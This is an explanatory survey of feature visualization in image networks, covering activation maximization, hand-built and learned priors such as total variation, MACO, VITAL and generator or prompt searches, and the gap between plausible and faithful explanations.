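# Natural-looking explanations of neural network features and what they can hide

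## Features, explanations, and two ways to judge them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numerical values used in that arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. The people who ran the training usually cannot tell what a given part of the network does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its oldest methods is to explain a part by showing what it responds to. Researchers do this by making an image, picking a label or writing a short description.

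An unrestricted search for such an explanation often produces something no one can read, so most methods steer the search towards results that look natural. This makes explanations easier to understand, but it can also make them wrong about the network, and someone who sees only the explanation can't tell when that has happened.

### Units, activations and features

A unit is one measurable element of a network, such as a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that do the same calculation, each at a different position in an image). A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. "Activation" can also mean the full list of numbers a layer produces for an input. This list is a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit in the layer. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in activation space tracks, such as the presence of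 fur or an edge at a certain angle.

Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of things they call features, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word only for representations of concepts that people can interpret, but they note that a network may also represent concepts with no natural human description.

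Curves make a good small example. InceptionV1, an image classifier that also goes by the name GoogLeNet, has units that respond to curves at particular angles. Unit 359 in the layer called mixed3b is odd: it responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, took it apart with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If h is the list of activations, the sparse autoencoder approximates it as

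h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is one feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus λ times the sum of the strengths, a penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

The sparse autoencoder split unit 359 mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the double curve weakened and the two single curves grew stronger.

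That supports reading unit 359 as two features sharing one unit, but the researcher chooses the size of the penalty, and nothing in the training rewards readable features, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and argues that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves as one continuous circle, and that neurons and sparse autoencoder features both capture only fragments of it. Single units don't have much special standing either. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most activate a random direction have as much in common as those that most activate a single unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also found random directions that made sense, though less often than single units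 did. The choice of method therefore partly determines what there is to explain.

### Searching for an input

To learn what a unit responds to, a researcher can look through a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most. The trouble, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, is that a photograph of a bird on a branch does not reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not contain the picture that would settle it. The alternative is to build the input from scratch. Write s(x) for the unit's activation on the input x. Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, is the search for

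x* = argmax s(x),

the input x for which s(x) is as high as possible. The same formula works if s is the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature. When researchers show the resulting image as an explanation of the unit, they call it a feature visualization.

A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels is a list of about 155,000 numbers, so trying out combinations is hopeless. Gradient ascent gets around this. The search starts from random noise. For every one of those numbers, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

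x_new = x_old + ε × (gradient of s at x_old),

where ε sets the size of the step. Training a network relies on the same calculus, except that training changes the network's weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The usual result is high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show a run on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early classifier AlexNet. The final image looks like coloured static to a person, although the network classifies it as a bell pepper. In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three researchers ran gradient ascent until the network's confidence in a chosen class reached 99.99%. They had hoped this would produce recognizable images, but the images were still mostly unrecognizable.

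Newer kinds of network have the same problem. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images. Every search collapsed into high-frequency noise unless it began from an image that already showed some structure. Even with such a starting image and several constraints, the searches for two channels produced jumbled or noisy pictures, although they succeeded in raising activation far above its ordinary range. One channel peaked at 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in ordinary use, and the other at 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5.

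Olah and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why this noise appears. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues offered a broader hypothesis in 2014. A classifier learns only to separate classes from one another, so the region of possible images that it assigns to "lion" may be vastly larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. A search that only maximizes the "lion" score can therefore end up far from any lion photograph.

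### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a natural input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network give a wrong output, although people can hardly see any difference. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f output that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

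while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They took images that AlexNet classified correctly and turned them into "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. What matters is the direction of the change, much more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 brought a small network's accuracy down to zero. Random noise some sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to people, yet left 51% of them correctly classified.

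Untrained networks have this weakness too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that in image networks with random weights, a single gradient step reaches an adversarial example with probability at least 0.95. For an input x of d numbers, a step of order ‖x‖/√d is enough. For 155,000 numbers, that is about ‖x‖/390, up to a constant factor. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions.

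Adversarial examples and noisy visualizations come from nearly the same procedure. Gradient ascent tends to produce static when it starts from random noise, and easily produces an adversarial example when it starts from a real photograph. But the fooling images of 2014 varied widely from run to run and were far from any photograph, while an adversarial example stays very close to the photograph it started from. The similar procedure is therefore only weak evidence that adversarial examples and noisy visualizations have the same cause.

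*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) strengthens the case by running the unconstrained search on both ordinary networks and robust ones, which had been trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary networks mostly gave patterns that are hard to make out, while robust networks gave recognizable objects. Since training against adversarial examples also cleared up the noise, both problems probably come from the network's sensitivity to patterns that people ignore. Some researchers argue that these patterns carry real information. Robust networks are still a long way from human vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions in which natural images vary with the corresponding directions for the inputs that networks accept, and found an overlap only slightly above chance even in the most robust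 models.

### Plausible and faithful

Whether an explanation convinces people is a separate question from whether it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction in the form that much later work uses. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For a single unit, that process is the computation that sets its activation, so a faithful explanation correctly describes what does and does not raise the activation.

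Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, there are no known correct explanations to compare it with. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when raters believe they are judging faithfulness. One of their examples is a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating human-written explanations. Its output will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided. They consider this dangerous in a courtroom, where a judge may assume that a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction gives the model's actual grounds for it. The step-by-step reasoning that language models write out is a current example. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), it often reads like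 a logical derivation but leaves out factors that affected the answer.

InceptionV1 contains an example of each fault. The basic visualization of unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, so "the top of a dog's head" is a plausible reading, but it is unfaithful. Olah and colleagues generated several images for the unit while forcing them to differ from one another, and some had no eyes, or had curves that bent upwards. The images all shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

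Unit 55 in layer mixed4e is the reverse case. Cat faces, fox faces and car bodies all activate it. A description that lists all three is faithful to what activates the unit, even though it sounds like a mistake and a reviewer might well reject it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must omit some of it, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They ask instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. "Fur" describes unit 143 more faithfully than "dog heads" does, but it still would not lead anyone to expect the spoon.

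Nobody can read a network's reasons directly, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They may erase the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. They may also intervene inside the network. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and others (2025) in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that the researchers had linked to Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as their account of the Texas feature implied. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, so how to check faithfulness remains an open problem.

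"Natural" and "useful" are easy to confuse with these terms. "Natural" describes an input of the kind that ordinary data contain, such as a photograph or fluent text. A photograph of a dog's head is natural, but it is misleading as an explanation of unit 143. Whether an explanation is "useful" depends on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. By contrast, a printout of all the network's weights leaves nothing out, but hardly anyone could use it.

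### From free search to real photographs

To get readable images, researchers restrict the search, often by subtracting a penalty:

x* = argmax [s(x) − R(x)],

where R(x) is large for inputs they want to avoid. A penalty or restriction of this sort is a regularizer. It expresses a prior, an assumption about which inputs are likely, and researchers either build the prior by hand or learn it from data.

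Olah and colleagues order the methods from the weakest constraint to the strongest. With no constraint, the search gives the noise described above. The next method penalizes high frequencies, the one after that requires that the image still activate the unit when shifted or rotated a little, and a stronger one uses priors that a second network has learned from real images. Under the strongest constraint, the researcher picks real images from the dataset instead of synthesizing them.

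With weak regularization, the picture contains little except what raises the activation, but it may not resemble any input the network receives in use. Stronger regularization makes the pictures more realistic, but it also brings in things that merely accompany the feature, such as the branch a bird sits on. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that a viewer may be unable to tell what in the picture comes from the network and what comes from the prior.

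*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts the conflict into mathematics. Let p be the probability distribution of natural images. The aim is a distribution q of explanatory images whose average activation is at least some level m, and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. With closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution departs from another, the solution has a well-known form:

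q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ s(x)),

where a higher m requires a higher λ. At λ = 0 the formula returns ordinary images, the same for every unit. As λ grows, the activation counts for more and p for less, and if p gives noise any probability at all, the samples can drift towards noise. The paper calls the demand for strong activation "faithfulness", which is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The dog-head image activated unit 143 strongly too.

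Weak constraints produce images that nobody can read, but strong ones may produce images that show the constraint instead of the network. Researchers can seldom tell from the image alone which it shows. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski strengthened two of their constraints, the muddy texture they had obtained for one sparse autoencoder feature became a clean, cable-like shape. They suggest that the stronger constraints helped the search escape an unreadable result, and the dataset images that activate the feature do fit the cable. Without those images, they could not have told whether the constraints had revealed the cable or created it by tidying the texture.

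## Hand-designed constraints on synthetic images

Hand-built priors are rules about what images look like. To control how strictly the search obeys such a rule, researchers multiply the penalty R(x) by a weight λ before subtracting it from the activation s(x):

x* = argmax [s(x) − λR(x)].

The larger λ is, the more activation the search gives up to reduce the penalty. Researchers choose λ, usually by looking at the pictures, and nothing in the network determines it. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings on a network close to AlexNet and kept four. For the same "gorilla" output, one combination gave mostly soft, low-frequency shapes, another fine detail, and another a sparse set of regions. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which visualizes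 a network that classifies tissue and cancer types, warns that such images depend on the optimization settings as well as on the network, so nobody should take them for faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

### Penalties on fine detail

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a strip of eight pixels it is

R(x) = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |x₈ − x₇|.

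The alternating pattern 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 changes at every step, so its total variation is 7. A single edge, 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, has a total variation of 1, and a uniform strip has 0. Suppose a unit's response is 5 to the alternating pattern, 3 to the edge and 0 to the uniform strip. Subtracting λ times the total variation from each response gives scores of 5 − 7λ, 3 − λ and 0.

| Pattern | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
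|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 5 | 3.6 | −2 | −23 |
| Single edge | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | −1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two scores are equal when 5 − 7λ = 3 − λ, which gives λ = 1/3. Between λ = 1/3 and λ = 3, the search returns the edge, although the unit responds more strongly to the alternating pattern. Above λ = 3, it returns the uniform strip. Someone who saw only the result for λ = 1 would call this unit an edge detector.

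A total variation penalty removes the static that ruins unconstrained images, but it also removes the textures of fur, feathers and fabric, because these too consist of differences between neighbouring pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that every penalty strength they tried smoothed away the fine, feather-like texture characteristic of one Stable Diffusion channel. Five other channels in the same layer looked cleaner with a mild penalty, so no single setting was right for the whole layer.

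Blurring the image as the search proceeds has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues alternated a step up the gradient with a slight blur:

x_new = blur(x_old + ε × gradient).

If the blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left neighbour, the alternating strip turns almost entirely grey in one step, while the edge only softens, to 0 0 0 0 ½ 1 1 1. Repeated blurring eventually blurs the edge away too, unless the gradient keeps restoring it. *Feature Visualization* notes that blurring in effect penalizes every frequency, higher ones more heavily, and that it discourages real edges along with noise. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels of similar value, preserves edges somewhat better.

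Yosinski and colleagues also shrank all pixel values a little at every step, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating, and set faint pixels to zero so that the main object would stand on an empty background. Zeroing faint pixels discards even context that adds a little to the activation. These older penalties are still in use. *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder using penalties on total variation and large pixel values, along with random transformations of the image.

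### Random transformations

Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that the search maximizes the average activation over many altered copies:

x* = argmax E[s(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation and E denotes the average. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

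This removes patterns that work only in one exact position. Suppose the unit in the example responds to the alternating strip only when the bright pixels fall in even positions. Its average response over two neighbouring positions is then 2.5 instead of 5. If the edge still scores 3 after a shift of one pixel, it now scores higher than the strip, without any penalty on fine detail. But the constraint also hides a unit's real dependence on exact position or angle. The curve units of InceptionV1, for example, respond to particular orientations. A rotation of 5 degrees makes little difference to them, but much wider rotations would average over the angles that distinguish one unit from another. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski allowed rotations of up to 45 degrees, along with larger shifts and changes of size, the hills and trees in one channel's image turned into abstract colour.

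### Searching in a different basis

A third technique leaves the image unrestricted and changes how the search moves. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel alternation (high frequencies). In natural images the broad waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues let the search adjust a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and build the image from it:

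x = F⁻¹(w · z),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and w is a list of weights, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. They chose the weights so that, for typical images, the entries of z are all about the same size and largely uncorrelated. They removed the correlations between colours too, and the resulting basis is called decorrelated.

Every image is still available and has the same activation as before, so the objective and its peaks are unchanged, but the speed of movement differs. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to z is the weight w times the slope with respect to the wave, and the change in z is multiplied by w again when it is converted back to the image. A wave therefore grows at a rate proportional to w². If w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and both have equal slopes, the fine wave grows a hundred times more slowly.

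This matters because gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, where every small change lowers the activation. Suppose the edge and the alternating strip are both such peaks. A search in pixel space, starting from grey, may reach the alternating strip, which has an activation of 5. In the new basis the broad shape grows first, so the search may stop at the edge, with an activation of 3, even though λ is zero.

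Olah and colleagues were unsure whether to count the change of basis as regularization. Their images kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, so the change might only speed up a search that would end in the same place anyway. But it still seemed to reduce high frequencies when every other constraint was switched off. The experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that the stopping point also affects how much high-frequency detail appears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski filtered high frequencies out of the gradient in a similar way and got clean images after 100 steps, but visible high-frequency artifacts returned when they ran the faster searches for 1,000 or 2,000 steps. An image can therefore lack fine patterns that a unit really responds to only because the search ended early.

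### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

These techniques work less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the Fourier method to visualize all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. This excess had not appeared with older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not remove it.

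Their method, MACO, turns the preference for natural frequencies into a fixed rule. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E[s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))].

Fel and colleagues optimized only the phases, because people recognize objects mainly from phase. This halves the number of values to optimize and removes λ. They used only two transformations, random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

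A large enough activation can outweigh a penalty, but it can't override MACO's rule, which fixes the magnitudes at natural values and lets only the phases vary. Natural magnitudes spread the energy over all frequencies and leave little for the highest. The alternating strip consists of a uniform grey plus the single highest-frequency wave, so no choice of phases can produce it, however strongly the unit responds to it. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualization may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a model uses, including spurious features.

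Natural magnitudes do not guarantee a natural image, either. Scrambling the phases of a photograph leaves its magnitudes unchanged but produces a cloudy texture with no objects in it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO, nevertheless asserts that the method keeps images within the natural distribution.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 visualizations per network, using three automatic scores. The first, which they call plausibility, uses the network's intermediate activations to measure how far a visualization is from real photographs of its class, and involves no human judgment. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the distance was 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 for the Fourier method. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, was also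 lower for MACO, at 231 compared with 250. The third score is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the images. VGG16 correctly classified 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet and 20% of the Fourier images.

All three scores measure recognizability, so if a network identified sharks by a quirk that no other network shares, an image that showed the quirk faithfully would score badly on all of them. Another experiment shows that the extra realism comes with a lower class score. Removing the crops and the noise from MACO raised the class score on FlexiViT from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs.

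Their study with 174 people comes closer to testing faithfulness. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden by a square, and chose the copy that would activate a given unit more. The odds of a correct answer were about two and a half times as high with unmasked MACO images as with no images. They were about twice as high with masked MACO images, which fade out regions that mattered little to the search. The Fourier images gave no significant benefit. However, all the units stood for nameable classes such as broccoli, peacock or cowboy boot. A person who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can often choose the copy where the broccoli is visible without knowing which of its properties the network relies on. In a pilot with an easier placement of the squares, people who saw no visualization were right 83% of the time.

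### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

A later method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), takes much more from photographs than MACO, which takes only average magnitudes. It searches for an image whose activations in several layers of the network have the same distribution as those of chosen reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

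The matching sorts the activations from the synthetic image and from the reference photographs, then pairs them by rank. Suppose one channel has activations of 7, 9, 0 and 8 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the photographs typically give 0, 1, 2 and 9. The matching pairs 9 with 9, 8 with 2, 7 with 1, and 0 with 0, so the average squared difference is (0 + 36 + 36 + 0)/4 = 18. The search reduces this difference by keeping one strong response and weakening two others, which suppresses the repeated eyes and snouts that activation maximization tends to produce. However, the loss does not depend on where in the image the strong response falls. Görgün and colleagues blame the matching for the unrealistic structure of some results, including a Persian cat.

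For units inside the network, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching, to keep out things that merely accompany the feature, such as the grass behind an animal. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it, so grass that contributes nothing gets a weight near zero.

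Görgün and colleagues leave relevance scores out of their main results for whole classes, and acknowledge that this involves a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness. For the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture made without relevance scores shows a complete mushroom. The picture made with them shows only the cap and the colour of the spores, which suggests that the network does not use the stem. The whole mushroom is easier to recognize, but the partial one is probably closer to what the network uses.

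VITAL does very well on tests of recognizability. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images for a ResNet50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. The ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because networks also classified the unrecognizable fooling images of 2014 with nearly complete confidence. VITAL's FID was 59, compared with 361 for MACO, as expected for a method that matches the statistics of real images.

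Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's dependence on its reference sets by adding 20 images from outside the class. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting synthetic images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while the ResNet50 still put 99.9% of them in the intended class. The network had not changed, so the loss of recognizability came entirely from the reference photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* lists MACO and VITAL among methods whose manual constraints may introduce external biases, and this experiment directly demonstrates the problem for VITAL.

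In a study with 58 volunteers, people rated VITAL's images above those of the other methods and described them in words closer to the true class. For inner units, they rated how well each image matched the patches that activate the unit most. VITAL had an advantage there because it builds its images to match such patches. A second study, with 42 people, used the hidden-square task. For nine inner units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues did not include a group without visualizations. Given the 83% in the MACO pilot, most of this success may not depend on the visualizations.

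Their measurements on 90 inner units are more informative about the network. They compared each unit's response to the synthetic images with its response to the 50 real images that activate it most. VITAL's images on average produced slightly higher activations than those real images, while the MACO and Fourier images produced clearly lower ones. This rules out one kind of failure, in which an image barely activates the unit it is supposed to explain. It cannot show which part of the image causes the activation, so it is not a full test of faithfulness. Other researchers have gone further and checked whether the network processes synthetic and real images in the same way.

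### Extending the methods to diffusion models

In May 2026 Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted these constraints to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise over many steps. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's technique, latent visualization by optimization, searches over latents.

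A feature can have different roles early and late in denoising, so they first find up to three steps at which it is most often among the most active. They then generate a starting image while adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. Next, gradient ascent adjusts the latent, with an option to mix in the amount of noise the model normally receives at that step. They also add two penalties to the usual constraints to keep the latent within the range the decoder can handle. One penalizes values beyond ±3, and the other keeps the average near 0 and the spread near 1.

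Constraining total variation and smoothing the gradient helped with single channels but hurt most of the sparse autoencoder features, where even a mild total variation constraint began to wash out the structure. The most striking success was feature 9984, whose visualizations consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activate it share this diagonal layout but no object or texture, and the layout is hard to notice without seeing the strokes first. Visualizations of another feature showed clear human figures at two of its three steps. At the third, the result resembled the starting picture, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best step.

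Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned all of this by eye on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, keeping a setting when its pictures looked better. They also compared the results with dataset images, which gives some check on faithfulness, but the tuning itself favored recognizable pictures.

### Is the noise an artifact of the network's layers?

Removing high frequencies would be harmless if they carried no information about what the network has learned, and there is good reason to think that some of them carry none. Many image networks shrink the image, either with strided convolutions, which move a small filter across it two pixels at a time, or with pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example of how this can create a pattern in the gradient. A two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves in steps of two over a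 completely uniform image. Each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is a regular grid of 1s and −1s, although the image contains no pattern. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out an extreme case that occurs in common ResNets, where a one-pixel filter moves in steps of two and three quarters of the positions receive no gradient at all.

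In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues tested this account on full-size networks. In a ResNet50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the source. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the effect. After they filtered out the high frequencies, the gradient still predicted changes in the network's output almost as well. Filtering also improved saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a decision. On a test that adds or deletes pixels in order of their marked importance, the simplest maps' score rose from 0.18 to 0.28, although scores on a second test of fidelity barely changed.

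This is strong evidence that a raw gradient exaggerates fine detail, but it doesn't show that the network ignores fine detail. A gradient is the exact local slope of the activation, so if it contains a checkerboard, adding a faint checkerboard to the image raises the activation, at least until the change is large enough for max-pooling to select a different pixel. The layers' design may explain why a network responds to such patterns, but the response is still part of what the network computes. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) provides evidence that fine patterns affect classifiers' answers. When a layer skips pixels, it can turn fine patterns into coarse ones, an effect known as aliasing. Changing the layers to reduce aliasing made classifiers more resistant to adversarial examples.

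Training can also build the effect into the weights, because its gradients pass through the same strided layers. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) argues that checkerboards in those gradients affect the filters a network learns. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested another cause. In the first layer of their network, the five lowest-frequency filters had average activations of 90, and the five highest-frequency filters had 5.4. To use both kinds of information, later units may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters, and those weights would amplify high frequencies in the gradient. If they are right, the noise partly reflects how the network weighs real visual information.

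The architectural account also leaves some cases unexplained. Vision transformers have no max-pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped these models less, but the Fourier visualizations with excessive high frequencies came from a vision transformer. Robust networks give recognizable images without a regularizer. Robust training changes a network's weights but not its strides or pooling, so those layers cannot be the only cause of the high frequencies. The weights do affect how much aliasing gets through. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites earlier measurements showing less aliasing in robust models.

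Filtering the gradient is therefore easier to justify than banning fine detail from the image. Filtering corrects a known bias in the search, and a fine pattern can still emerge if it consistently raises the activation. Total variation and MACO suppress fine patterns whatever their source. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* raises the same concern, that regularization may suppress useful features in an ordinary network's representation. Some of the suppressed patterns may be non-robust features, which help the network predict correctly even though people cannot see them.

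## Learned image generators as priors

Total variation and MACO each express one simple fact about natural images as a formula. A generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, can capture much more because researchers train it on real photographs. Searching only among images a generator can produce gives more realistic visualizations than penalties did. But the result also depends on the generator's training data and on the kinds of image it cannot produce.

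### Searching a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the search over pixels with a search over a generator's inputs. Their generator G turns a code y, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. Earlier work had trained it to run part of CaffeNet backwards: given the activations that a photograph causes in one of the last layers, it had to rebuild the photograph. Meanwhile, a second network learned to tell the rebuilt images from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realism. To visualize a unit with activation s, the computer looks for

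y* = argmax [s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

and shows the image G(y*). Neither network changes during the search. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code. Each number in the code can affect the whole image, so a step tends to change an object instead of scattered pixels.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit. The images were best when the network under study was CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a ResNet. This may be because the generator was built from CaffeNet's activations and so suits CaffeNet. They also considered that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks. Under either explanation, a poor image does not mean that the unit has learned something unclear.

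They also tested whether the images showed what the units respond to or just what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new networks, each with 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. Although the generator had learned only from normal photographs, it produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal images for the ordinary ones.

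This is good evidence that a learned prior does not force every image to look normal. However, a person can easily see all three alterations, and they affected every training image in the altered classes. The test does not show whether the generator could produce a faint, fine pattern of the kind that total variation removes. The generator did have limits, since it drew the faces of people and animals badly for units inside the network.

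A code search can also reveal a shortcut that a network has learned. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still captioned it as containing a bird. But they shared Olah and colleagues' concern that a powerful prior may add some of what appears in the images.

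### Searching over prompts

Later methods use a text-to-image diffusion model as the generator and search for a prompt. A text encoder normally turns each word of a prompt into a vector. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, keep some words fixed, such as "a texture of", and let the search adjust one or more further vectors freely. These vectors need not match any word, so the result is called a soft prompt. The search looks for the prompt t with the highest average activation,

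t* = argmax E[s(G(t, z))],

where z is the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. They draw new noise at every step, because a prompt fitted to one noise pattern could not produce varied images.

For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers, whereas the 2016 generator had produced bees. DiffExplainer also produced the American flag for "flagpole" and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues argue that the 2016 generator could only reproduce patterns from its own training data and may therefore conceal a classifier's biases, while DiffExplainer's prompts give access to a wider range of images.

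The flowers suggest that CaffeNet uses context to recognize bees, but they don't show that it ignores the bees, since images of either can activate the output strongly. The bird captions also show that a code search can leave out the named object. In a better test, the researchers know in advance what the explanation should show. Pennisi and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs in which each age range was paired with one ethnic group, for example 10 to 19 with Black faces and 60 to 69 with White faces. DiffExplainer's images displayed the planted link, but it was one that people can easily see and name.

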